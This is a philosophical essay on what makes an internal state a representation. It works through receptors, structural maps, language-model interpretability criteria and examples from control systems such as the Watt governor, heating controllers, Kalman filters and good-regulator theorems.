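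Structural matches are also very common. In mathematics, a homomorphism maps one set of things to another so that when two things in the first set are related, their counterparts in the second are related in a corresponding way. Morgan points out that a New York subway map might match the connections among some of its reader's neurons, but it certainly isn't a map of those neurons.

Ramsey's main response is that the scientist's question settles which match counts. If we want to know how a rat gets home, its internal map is a map of its surroundings and not of some stars that happen to have the same layout. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been about anything in particular until humans studied them. He prefers the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's account, in which an internal structure represents an external one if the two match, the external one causally maintains the match,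 and the match guides the animal's behaviour towards the external one.

### Do receptors and structural representations differ?

Gallistel's conditions make the account more plausible, but Morgan argues that receptors also meet them. A fruit fly has neurons whose activity rises and falls with temperature, so differences in activity match differences in temperature. The temperature causes this match, and the fly depends on it to avoid heat. A receptor with only two states has the same features in a simpler form. Morgan says that a car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge but is still a measuring instrument.

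Morgan also gives the example of circadian clocks, which plants have as well as animals. These biochemical cycles match the Earth's rotation, are kept set by daylight, and control activities that have to happen at the right time. But the Somalian cavefish has lived in darkness for millions of years, and its clock has a period of about 47 hours and doesn't respond to any external cycle that it helps the fish deal with. Morgan therefore thinks that a plant's clock is a representation on both Gallistel's and Dretske's accounts, while the cavefish's clock is not one on either. He concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, and that neither idea captures what is special about minds.

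One might try to restore the difference by asking for more. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set four conditions for a structural representation:

- It corresponds in structure to something relevant to the system's task.
- The correspondence guides what the system does.
- The system can use it "offline", as when a rat plans a route before setting out.
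- The system can detect when the correspondence is poor, and can then correct it.

Few taps could meet the last two conditions. Ramsey's toy car also fails them, because its groove works only while the car is moving and never changes. The extra conditions therefore distinguish maps from simple receptors, but they also exclude his favourite example.

Facchin argues that a similarly demanding account, by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, also fails, because some receptors meet all of its conditions. Facchin holds that receptors merely link causes to effects and so aren't representations, which means that meeting the conditions isn't enough to make something a representation. Morgan and Facchin agree that receptors and structural representations overlap, but Morgan counts the receptors as representations, while Facchin denies that structural representations represent anything.

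Someone who finds maps in the head more convincing than the claim that no receptor represents can reverse Facchin's argument. If meeting the conditions is enough, the receptors that meet them are representations after all. The argument shows that we can't keep both claims, but not which one to give up. The examples also give limited support to Facchin's choice. We were confident that the firing pin doesn't represent because it has a single effect and works only when someone pulls the trigger. A receptor that could also guide action when its object is absent, and that changed after an error, would do much more than a firing pin. It would still be a cause with effects, but so is every working part of a machine, including anything that deserves to be called a map. Lee and Calder make a related point about hearts, which biologists call pumps because they work the same way as the pumps people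 build.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) focuses on what a state's relation to the world explains, rather than on what kind of state it is. Shea starts with a task that a system performs reliably across a range of circumstances, and performs because evolution or learning, for example, has favoured that result. On his account, an internal state represents a condition if a relation between the two helps to explain how the system performs the task.

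The relation between a state and what it represents can be a correlation or a structural correspondence. Many correlations are irrelevant. The cells for the reward zone in a mouse's hippocampus may correlate with a place on the track, the pattern on the wall there and the amount of light reaching the mouse's eyes. But the sugar water is at the place, and the pattern matters only because it goes with the place. Shea would choose the correlation that most directly explains the mouse's success, so the cells represent the place. For a structural correspondence, the system's processing must also be sensitive to the relations between internal states that match relations in the world.

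This requirement matters when a system has an internal map but doesn't use it. Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to five rooms, which corridors join in a ring: dock, kitchen, ward, laboratory, store and back to the dock. The robot has one unit for each room, which switches on when the robot is there. Whenever it travels directly between two rooms, the link between their units gets stronger. After a month, five of the ten possible links are strong, one for each corridor, and an engineer could draw the floor plan from them.

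But suppose the robot steers by a separate table with twenty entries, such as "at the dock, going to the laboratory: take the east door". Nothing in the robot reads the links. If the engineer erased them, the robot would make the same deliveries. The links correspond to the floor plan, but on Shea's account they don't represent it. The units, however, may well represent the room the robot is in, because it needs them to find the right entry in the table.

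Now the engineer replaces the table with a planner. It gives the unit for the destination an activity of 1, and the activity spreads along the strong links, halving at each step. The robot then goes to whichever neighbouring room has the most active unit. If the destination is the laboratory, the activities are:

| | Laboratory | Ward | Kitchen | Dock | Store | From the dock, the robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
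| All five links intact | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Store |
| Link between store and laboratory erased | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | Kitchen |

Erasing one link makes the robot take the long way round, as we would expect if the link means "there is a corridor here". The link can also be wrong. If builders brick up the corridor between the store and the laboratory and the link remains, the robot will go to the store and find a wall. The links may be identical to those of the robot with the table, and an engineer would decode the same floor plan from both robots, but only the robot with the planner uses it.

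The links alone don't determine which room each unit stands for. The ring of five units can be paired with the ring of five rooms in ten ways that keep neighbours next to neighbours (five rotations, each with or without a reflection). The links would also match five people sitting at a round table. One pairing is correct because each unit switches on in a particular room. The planner therefore depends on both a structural correspondence and a set of correlations.

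In the rat's hippocampus, if cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, the connections among them match the layout of the arena. But those connections are a map for the rat only if its choice of route depends on them. The silencing experiment by Gobbo and colleagues didn't test this directly, because it suppressed the cells themselves. That would have impaired a rat that used only the cells' correlations with places, as well as one that used the relations among the cells.

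### Three recent sets of criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies these ideas to language models. In one of her imagined cases, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. For that to be true, something in the model has to represent parts of speech and get this word's wrong.

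Harding considers the whole pattern of activations that a component produces across the inputs of a task. She suggests that it represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information:* the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use:* the model uses that information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

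She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and most of her paper is about how to test them by intervening on a model.

According to Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman claims that these four conditions are together sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary.

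A street map illustrates the condition about exploiting information. Someone who can use the map only to mop up spilt milk has information about the streets but can't exploit it. Yetman also uses maps to explain two disagreements with Harding. One is that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, but a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other, and treating each journey separately would lose some of that explanation.

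Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation. If a driver holds an accurate map the wrong way round, she will reliably get lost. If the map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do fine. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself determine whether the driver succeeds. This is a good objection to the idea that representation and misrepresentation explain success and failure by themselves. It is a weaker objection to Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, as it is with both of Yetman's maps.

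Yetman's conditions may also be less demanding than they look. The sensor in an automatic tap is part of the tap's mechanism and carries information about hands. The tap exploits that information, and it responds to different hands in different bathrooms. If the conditions are sufficient, the sensor seems to represent hands, which is what Ramsey wanted to rule out. One could accept this and call the sensor a very simple representation, as Morgan's treatment of oil lights suggests. Otherwise, "robust" behaviour must mean more than coping with small disturbances.

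Baker and colleagues don't look for a single set of conditions. They describe three ways in which researchers use the word: for states that carry information, for states whose information a system could use, and for states that a system does use. A small example shows how these differ. No linear classifier can tell whether two units, each 0 or 1, have different values, even though the information is there. Now add a third unit that is 1 only when the first two are both 1. The sum

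first + second − 2 × third

is 1 when the first two differ and 0 when they don't. The third unit adds no information, since the first two determine its value, but it puts the answer in a form that a linear reader can use. Whether anything in the system reads that sum is a separate matter.

Whether information is usable depends on the system reading it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina, whose signals contain information about which objects are in view, with an encrypted file. The rest of the visual system can identify the objects from those signals, much as someone with the key can read the file, but a simple decoder can't. Researchers who choose a linear decoder are assuming something about what information the brain or network can use.

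The criteria also differ in what they count as a mistake, whether the system makes it or the researcher who describes the system:

| Account | What the state must do | How a system's error comes in | When a researcher's attribution fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Carry information about a property that the system uses for a task, and be capable of misrepresenting it | Error must be possible in principle | The information is absent or unused, or the state could never be wrong |
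| Yetman | Carry exploitable information that enables robust behaviour, and play a part in the mechanism | No requirement that error be possible | Failing a condition removes this reason for the attribution but does not refute it |
| Baker and colleagues: information | Depend statistically on the thing | Offers no way to identify error | There is no dependence, or it is spurious |
| Baker and colleagues: usable | Carry information relevant to a goal, in a format that some reader could use | Error is relative to an assumed goal or reader | The information is irrelevant to the goal, or that reader can't extract it |
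| Baker and colleagues: used | Affect later processing or behaviour | Error shows up when the state drives a mistaken action | The state has no effect, or its effects don't fit the supposed content |

Baker and colleagues don't rank these uses, because each answers a different question. An engineer adapting a network to a new task may care only whether its activations contain the right information in a convenient form. Someone who wants to know why the original network gave a certain answer needs to know what information it used. Requiring that the information be used can also exclude too much. A person who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound may get nothing from it until she learns the language, though the pattern was stored all along.

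Problems arise when a researcher has evidence for one claim and makes another. At a conference in 2024, the reviewers asked visitors to their poster which of the three ideas they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in their publications. The poll was small and informal, but nobody reported relying on a more demanding idea in their publications than the one they had in mind. Some researchers had use in mind but relied on usable information in their publications. A reader who takes "represents" in such a paper to mean "uses" will credit the paper with a result it doesn't contain.

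### Content as a gloss, and content that earns its place

Shea treats it as a fact about the robot that its links represent corridors. Other philosophers think this attribution depends partly on who makes it. Frances Egan, most recently in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), divides a computational explanation into two parts. The theory proper specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. The content is a "gloss" that scientists add to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain.

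One of Egan's examples is a model of how people reach for things. The mechanism subtracts one vector from another. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), the result is (3, 4), which is how far and in which direction the hand has to move. According to Egan, the theory proper specifies only that the mechanism subtracts vectors. The same mechanism could do this in another device where the numbers had nothing to do with hands. We say it represents the positions of the hand and the cup because we want to understand how someone picks up a cup.

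An attribution of content can still be wrong on Egan's view. If the mechanism adds the vectors instead of subtracting them, the theory underneath the gloss is false. If its inputs don't vary with the positions of the hand and the cup in ordinary conditions, the gloss doesn't connect the computation with reaching. But if two glosses fit the mechanism and its surroundings, and each helps with a different question, Egan sees no further fact that makes one of them the true content.

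Morgan's complaint about rats waiting for researchers might seem to apply here too, but Egan can reply that the rat's mechanism worked just as well before anyone studied it, and only the description had to wait. I think this reply is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't resolve her disagreement with Shea. Egan can explain the hospital robot's choice of route to the laboratory by how activity spreads through the links. Shea will add that the robot arrived because the links match the corridors, and that they would have matched whether or not anyone described them that way. Egan can accept the match, but she denies that it amounts to a special relation of representing, in addition to the computation, the surroundings and our interest in deliveries.

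Rosa Cao, who co-wrote the review with Baker and Lange, takes a more pragmatic position in *Putting Representations to Use* (2022). She holds that a claim about representations is justified by what it helps us explain, and that this puts demands on the system as well as on the scientist. In a passage that Yetman quotes, she writes that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". The robot with the planner passes this test because erasing the link for a corridor makes it avoid that corridor, while the robot with the table fails because the erasure doesn't change its behaviour. An erasure that simply made the robot stop would not show that the link represented the corridor, just as cutting the nerves to a rat's legs stops the rat without showing what it has stored.

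Cao would count an attribution as mistaken if changes to the state had no effect, or had effects that made no sense given the supposed content. She could also reject one that added nothing to a plain causal account, which seems reasonable for the tap. Her view lets what counts as a representation vary with what we are trying to explain, which will not satisfy someone who wants one final list of the brain's representations. Baker and colleagues suggest that we need such a list less than it seems. Once we know which idea of representation a scientist is using, we can ask whether the brain or network really has the structure and effects she attributes to it, and she can be wrong about that however philosophers define "representation".

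## When a control system represents what it regulates

A control system keeps some quantity near a target, as a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees. Engineers can describe completely how a simple one works, so if philosophers still disagree about whether it represents anything, their dispute shows what each of them requires of a representation.

Some machines work toward a target without measuring the result, which engineers call open-loop control. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whether or not the bread is burning. A feedback controller measures the quantity it regulates, compares it with the target (or set point), and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. In a heated room, the heater changes the temperature, which changes the error, which in turn changes what the heater does next.

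### The Watt governor

In the 1780s James Watt needed to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed, although the boiler pressure and the load kept changing. He adapted a device from windmills:

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. They swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster.
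3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that the valve partly closes when the arms rise.
4. Less steam then reaches the engine, the flywheel slows, and the arms fall and open the valve again.

If the spindle turns at a constant Ω radians per second, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (l Ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long settle at 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at 54 degrees when it makes 55.

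The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. He offered the governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. Bechtel answers each of his four arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder's main argument is that calling the arm angle a representation explains nothing, since the usual explanations of the governor never use the word. Bechtel replies that those explanations still use the idea. The engine runs on steam pressure, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added a part that turns speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. Anyone explaining the device to a beginner would start by saying that the angle registers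 the speed.

Van Gelder also argues that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he requires that something use the angle, as the valve does. Van Gelder then denies that there is even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 50 turns a minute to 55, the arms stay at 44 degrees for a moment, and the valve stays set for the old speed. For Bechtel this is just a brief misrepresentation. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a radiation alarm would represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms.

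Van Gelder's deepest argument, in his view, is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel sees no reason why a stand-in can't affect what it stands in for. This seems right, since a driver's reading of her speedometer is still a reading of her speed even though it affects how fast she drives.

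Bechtel's replies show that the arm angle could be a representation, but they don't fully answer van Gelder's main argument. If someone lifts the arms by hand while the engine is running normally, the valve closes and the engine slows, just as if it had been running too fast. This effect fits the claim that the angle represents engine speed, but it doesn't establish it. A gun's firing pin doesn't represent the trigger, even though pushing the pin has the same effect as pulling the trigger.

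In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), Chemero separates the claim that systems like the governor contain no representations from the claim that we don't need to mention representations to explain them. Critics of representation tend to treat the two as one. Using a definition based on what a state is for, he gives reasons to think the first claim is false. But he still challenges defenders of representation to say what the notion adds once we have equations for how the arms and the engine change together.

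Nielsen agrees that a vague remark about standing in adds nothing. On his view, a representational account has to be as detailed as the equations and, in particular, specify what the valve can use. Such an account is compatible with the equations, which describe how the representation behaves over time. One could add that an engineer might replace the arms with an electrical speed sensor and a motor on the valve. The equations would change, but both governors would work because something the valve can respond to varies with speed. The representational account gives this common reason, though someone like Ramsey could also give it by calling both devices relays.

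### A room that loses 500 watts

The arms register the present speed but keep no record of earlier speeds. A heating controller can be almost as simple and still store something.

Suppose a room loses heat at 500 watts and the target is 20 degrees. (In a real room the loss would fall slightly as the room cooled, which we can ignore.) A proportional controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error, here at 250 watts for each degree below the target:

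power = 250 × (20 − temperature)

At 20 degrees the heater is off, so the room cools. At 19 degrees it gives 250 watts, which is too little to stop the cooling. At 18 degrees it gives 500 watts, and the temperature settles there, 2 degrees below target. A stronger response of 500 watts per degree would halve the gap but not close it, because the heater produces heat only when the room is below target. Watt's governor has the same fault. A heavier load requires more steam, so the arms have to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs slower.

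An integral controller removes the gap by keeping a running total of past errors. Let the heater's power be the proportional part plus a stored value, which starts at zero and grows by 25 watts every ten minutes for each degree of error. Let 500 watts of spare heat warm the room by one degree in ten minutes. Starting from the settled state of the proportional controller, the room then behaves as follows:

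| Time | Temperature | Proportional part | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18.0° | 500 W | 0 W |
| 1 hour | 18.8° | 311 W | 266 W |
| 2 hours | 19.5° | 134 W | 402 W |
| 4 hours | 19.9° | 23 W | 484 W |
| Settled | 20.0° | 0 W | 500 W |

The stored value keeps changing as long as there is an error, so it can settle only when the error is zero. The proportional part is then zero too, and the stored value has to match the heat loss exactly. No one entered the room's 500-watt heat loss into the controller, and it has no instrument for measuring heat loss.

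Does the stored value represent the heat loss? It carries information about the loss, since on a milder day, when the room loses 300 watts, the value settles at 300. But the proportional controller's error carries the same information, because an observer can multiply the 2 degrees by 250 and get 500 watts. So carrying information doesn't distinguish the controller that stores something from the one that doesn't.

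The controller also uses the stored value. If an engineer changes it to 700 watts after the room has settled, the heater puts out 700 watts, which would be right for a room losing that much heat but is 200 watts too much for this one. The room then warms, which makes the error negative and brings the value back down.

The stored value can be wrong. If someone opens a window and the heat loss jumps to 800 watts, the value is 300 watts too low. The room cools, and the resulting temperature error raises the value until it is right again. Such correction is part of what Lee and Calder require of a structural representation, although the controller detects only that the temperature is off. If the thermometer reads a degree too low, the controller will hold the room at 21 degrees and register no error.

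It is harder to say what the value is wrong about. If a visitor gives off 100 watts, the value settles at 400, although the walls lose as much heat as before. If the heater delivers only 80 per cent of the power it is set to, the value settles at 625. So the value matches the heat loss only when the heater works properly and nothing else warms the room. In every case, though, it matches the heater setting that will hold this room on target. On Shea's account, that setting is the better candidate for the value's content, because it explains the controller's success most directly.

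The stored value can also control the heater for a while without temperature readings. Suppose the thermometer fails and the controller treats the missing reading as an error of zero. The proportional controller turns the heater off, and the room starts to cool by a degree every ten minutes. The integral controller keeps supplying 500 watts, and the room stays at 20 degrees until the heat loss changes. The governor's arms can't do this, but a rat can do much more if it plans a route before setting out. The controller can't use its stored value to work out what would happen if someone opened the window.

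By criteria like Harding's (information, use and the possibility of error), the stored value counts as a representation, though a very modest one. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to add a requirement, most naturally that the system plan with the value or use it for several purposes.

### An estimate with an uncertainty

A Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, comes closer to what most people mean by an estimate. It stores two numbers, a best guess about some quantity and a variance that expresses how uncertain the guess is. Before each new reading, it predicts the quantity and increases the variance to allow for changes since the last one. It then compares the reading with the prediction and corrects both numbers:

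K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

Here P is the variance of the prediction, R is the variance of the reading's error, and K, the gain, is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction.

Suppose the filter predicts a heat loss of 500 watts, give or take 100 (a variance of 10,000). A rough reading, calculated from the heater's power and the room's rate of warming, is 600 watts. If readings are typically off by 100 watts, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves to 550. If they are typically off by 200, K is 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 520. When no readings arrive, the filter can keep predicting, but its variance grows.

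The filter's uncertainty affects how much it changes its estimate after a given prediction error, whereas the integral controller always changes its stored value by the same amount for the same error. Even when the filter's estimate is accurate, the filter can still be wrong because its uncertainty is too low.

The filter and the integral controller are more alike than they look. If the quantity drifts at a steady average rate and the readings are equally good throughout, the filter's variance and K soon settle. An engineer could then delete the variance and fix K at its final value without changing any later estimate. The remaining program adds a fixed fraction of an error to a stored number, as the integral controller does. The two still use different errors, since the filter's is the gap between reading and prediction and the controller's is the gap between temperature and target. We can't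 tell from the update rule alone which of these gaps a stored number tracks.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

The integral controller reached the right number although no one designed it to represent the heat loss. Some theorists have concluded that successful control always requires a model. The best-known statement of this view is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby.

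Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than the title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." They considered a regulator whose responses, together with the system's states, determine an outcome, and called it good if it made that outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. This makes it a model in their sense, because each state of the system maps to a state of the regulator.

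In a greenhouse with two identical heaters and a window, a regulator that turns on heater A on cold days and opens the window on hot ones is a model. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between heaters A and B on cold days keeps the greenhouse just as comfortable, but it isn't a model, because it can respond differently to the same weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof therefore covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The word "model" is also misleading, because a regulator that responds to each state with a fixed reflex would qualify even though it stores and predicts nothing. If one response suited every state, a regulator that always gave that response would qualify too.

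The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is more specific about what a controller must contain. It applies when the disturbances come from a source that changes by its own fixed rule, and the controller must completely remove their effect in the long run, even if the properties of the controlled system differ slightly from what the designer expected. Such a controller has to use feedback from the error and include a copy of the rule by which the disturbances change.

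The integral controller is the simplest example. A steady heat loss is constant, and so is the stored value when the error is zero. To cancel a loss that varies in a regular daily wave, the controller would need a part that can produce a daily wave by itself. The principle therefore requires the controller to match the pattern of the disturbance. The theorem doesn't supply the figure of 500 watts, which has to come from the room.

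Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a later and more general version by the control theorists Hepburn and Wonham, and set out four assumptions:

1. The environment changes by its own rule, the controlled system (the plant) responds to both the environment and the controller, and the controller can observe the plant's whole state.
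2. The controller succeeds, so that from any starting point the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once on target, the controller runs open-loop, without responding to the plant.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under the first three assumptions, the controller's behaviour while the system is on target is a simplified version of the behaviour of the whole system, including the controller itself. It becomes a model of the environment only with the fourth assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice. The third is also strong, because a heating controller in a draughty room, for example, has to keep reacting to small changes even when the temperature is within the permitted range.

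They add that a model in this sense is a map between the states of two systems. The map is part of a designer's or theorist's description, and the controller needn't contain any mechanism that uses it. The definition even allows trivial models, in which we can't learn anything about the rest of the system from the model's state because the two don't interact.

### Beliefs that fit every regulator

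Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including robots and animals that seem to have no model, so they redefined "having a model". Under their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its surroundings.

Their definitions start from pairs of states, one of the agent and one of its environment. The observer chooses a *good set* of pairs in which the agent's goal counts as satisfied. A *regulating set* is a nonempty collection of these good pairs that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

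Take a thermostat whose heater warms the room by a degree at each step when it is on, and lets it cool by a degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room has cooled to 19 degrees, switches it off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is to stay between 19 and 21. Six pairs satisfy it, but two of them lead straight out. With the heater on at 21 the room goes to 22, and with the heater off at 19 it goes to 18. The other four form a cycle:

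on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

These four pairs are the regulating set, R. The *belief map* assigns to each state x of the agent all the states y of the environment that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

When the heater is on, we interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when the heater is off, that it is at 20 or 21.

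These beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 degrees with the heater on could infer that it would next be at 20 or 21. If she then learned that it had reached 21, she would be certain. The thermostat switches off at 21, and we then interpret it as believing "20 or 21", which is less precise than what she knows but still includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, as long as the agent never rules out a possibility that its earlier beliefs and the latest reading leave open.

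Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator with regulating set R exactly when the beliefs that R defines change consistently in this way, always imply that the agent's goal is satisfied, and are free of contradiction in at least one state. The proof is short because the two sides describe the same facts. The belief map is the regulating set sorted by the agent's state, and requiring beliefs to update consistently is the same as requiring the system to stay in the set.

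This explains both why the theorem is so general and why it can't show much about any particular system. It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer assigns it one belief. That belief may be a complicated one about the door, but it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They also imagine a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Her states depend on what she finds out, so the beliefs the observer assigns to her should reflect her knowledge of the case. The thermostat is in between, with two states and two beliefs.

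They also say that the model depends on the observer as much as on the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use if there are several. A different observer could choose differently and attribute different beliefs to the agent. The choice isn't arbitrary, though, because an interpretation works only if the system's behaviour has the required pattern.

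We can always attribute a model to the system, but that is not enough to show that the system has a representation. First, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge, the definitions treat agent and environment alike, apart from a modelling convention. We could therefore call the room the agent and say that at 19 degrees it believes the heater is on. Mutual information has the same symmetry. Second, the observer defines the attributed beliefs so that they are true whenever the system is inside the regulating set. They can be false only after something has pushed the system out of it.

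We can still use the theorem to decide what to test. Suppose the room is at 19 degrees with the heater on, and someone flips the thermostat's internal state to "off". We now have to attribute to the thermostat the false belief that the room is at 20 or 21. The room cools to 18, as we would expect if that belief had kept the heater off. The doorstop has no internal state to flip. The thermostat's belief is as crude as a belief can be, but it depends on an internal state that varies and has effects.

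### World models recovered from behaviour

*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, examines agents that can achieve many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper assumes that the agent comes close to the best possible chance of success on every goal in a large family, including goals that take many steps in sequence. It proves that an observer can then approximately recover the probability of each next state from the agent's choices alone. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to the best performance.

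The method resembles finding out what someone believes by offering her bets. Suppose a delivery robot presses a lift button that works 70 per cent of the time. We give it a goal that it can meet either by getting the lift to come more than six times in ten tries or by getting it to come six times or fewer. The chance of more than six is 65 per cent, so a good robot tries for that. If we raise the dividing line to seven, the chance of seven or fewer is 62 per cent, so a good robot switches to the lower option. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred tries, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

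This theorem is harder to satisfy trivially than the one by Virgo and colleagues, since a doorstop can't pursue such a variety of goals. It depends on competence over long sequences of actions. Richens and colleagues also show that agents that care only about an action's immediate result needn't reveal these probabilities.

An observer can't tell from the robot's choices alone whether it stores the 70 per cent and uses it. One robot might keep the number 0.7 in memory and calculate its chances each time, while another might use a huge table listing what to do for every goal and situation. If they make the same choices, the observer recovers the same probability from both, just as an engineer could draw the same floor plan from two hospital robots when only one of them used its links. Changing 0.7 to 0.4 in the first robot would change its choices coherently across many goals. Getting the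 same effect in the second would mean rewriting much of the table, because no single entry stands for the button's reliability.

The size of the table is an argument for a stored model. The number of possible goals grows very quickly with their length, so a system with limited memory couldn't store a separate entry for each. It would have to use what the goals have in common, most obviously the probabilities, so an agent of realistic size probably encodes these in some compact form. This doesn't show where the encoding is, or whether all the agent's decisions draw on a single value for the button. The theorem concerns the policy, the rule connecting situations and goals with actions, and systems that work very differently inside can follow the same policy.

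### Set points and motor commands

A controller may represent how things are, but it also has a target, and a target of 20 degrees isn't false when the room is at 18. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly neglected such states. She calls a state descriptive if it carries information about the world and directive if it shapes what the system does, and allows that one state can be both. A descriptive representation is true or false, whereas a directive one is satisfied or unsatisfied.

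Ward applies Ramsey's job description challenge to directive states. She calls a state a trigger if it reliably causes one behaviour. When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but she sees no more reason to say that the firing represents the command "contract" than to say that the heart tells the blood to distribute oxygen.

On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. It must make a specific contribution to an outcome, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome, and it must be able to bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, can produce a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions, depending on the object. Saying that the state represents grasping explains how the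 monkey succeeds although its movements vary. The first condition excludes states of the cerebellum that maintain balance, because they contribute to almost everything the animal does, including throwing a ball.

Ward applies her test to the Watt governor. The angle of the arms controls the valve, but she concludes that it isn't a directive representation (an instruction to the valve) because it can move the valve in only one way, through the linkage. This leaves open whether the angle describes the engine's speed.

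The set point of a heating system seems a better candidate. Moving it from 20 to 21 degrees makes the room a degree warmer, so its contribution is specific. The same set point produces 500 watts of heating on one day and 300 on another, but it is unclear whether these are different behaviours or one behaviour in different amounts. Ward considers a similar problem with the heart, which can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If every difference in rate counted as a different behaviour, almost any directive state would qualify. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation might determine which differences matter, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. She acknowledges difficulties with both suggestions.

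If we apply Ward's standard for hearts to heaters, the set point of a simple thermostat is a trigger rather than a representation. It is much more clearly a representation in a building where it can turn on a boiler, close the blinds or start an air conditioner, depending on the weather. Ward requires only that a state could work in several ways, so the set point would count even in a year when only the boiler ran.

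Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Lewis connect directive content with behaviour in the opposite way. They hold that a signal is more like a command the more rigidly its receiver responds to it, and more like a report if the response depends on other things. Ward answers that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. If rigid coupling were enough to make something a representation, the heartbeat would be a command.

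Her account implies that neuroscientists shouldn't describe activity close to the muscles as motor commands in any sense that involves content. She admits this departs from current practice, but thinks scientists need a stricter standard. The integral controller's 500 watts would fail the same test as a command to the heater, since the heater has only one way of carrying it out. It has a better claim to be a representation if we take it as a description of what the room needs, because it can be wrong and the controller will then correct it.

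## What it means for a representation to be stored

The heating controller keeps its 500-watt value in one place, where an engineer can find and change it. This is the simplest form of storage, a record with its own vehicle. But people also call something stored when a system has only a lasting disposition to produce an active state in response to a cue. For example, a rat back in its start box produces activity for the right well. People also call know-how stored when it lies in the way a mechanism works, such as a swimmer's ability to do a flip-turn. A record usually gives a system a disposition to respond to cues, but a system can have that disposition without containing anything we would call a record.

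### Explicit, implicit and tacit content

Daniel Dennett drew similar distinctions in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item with that content that the system can interpret and use. It represents something implicitly if its explicit contents logically imply it, and tacitly if the content lies in how the system works. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, retells Dennett's example of a pocket calculator, which answers 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to arithmetic. It doesn't look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4, because its circuits contain no explicit statement of arithmetic.

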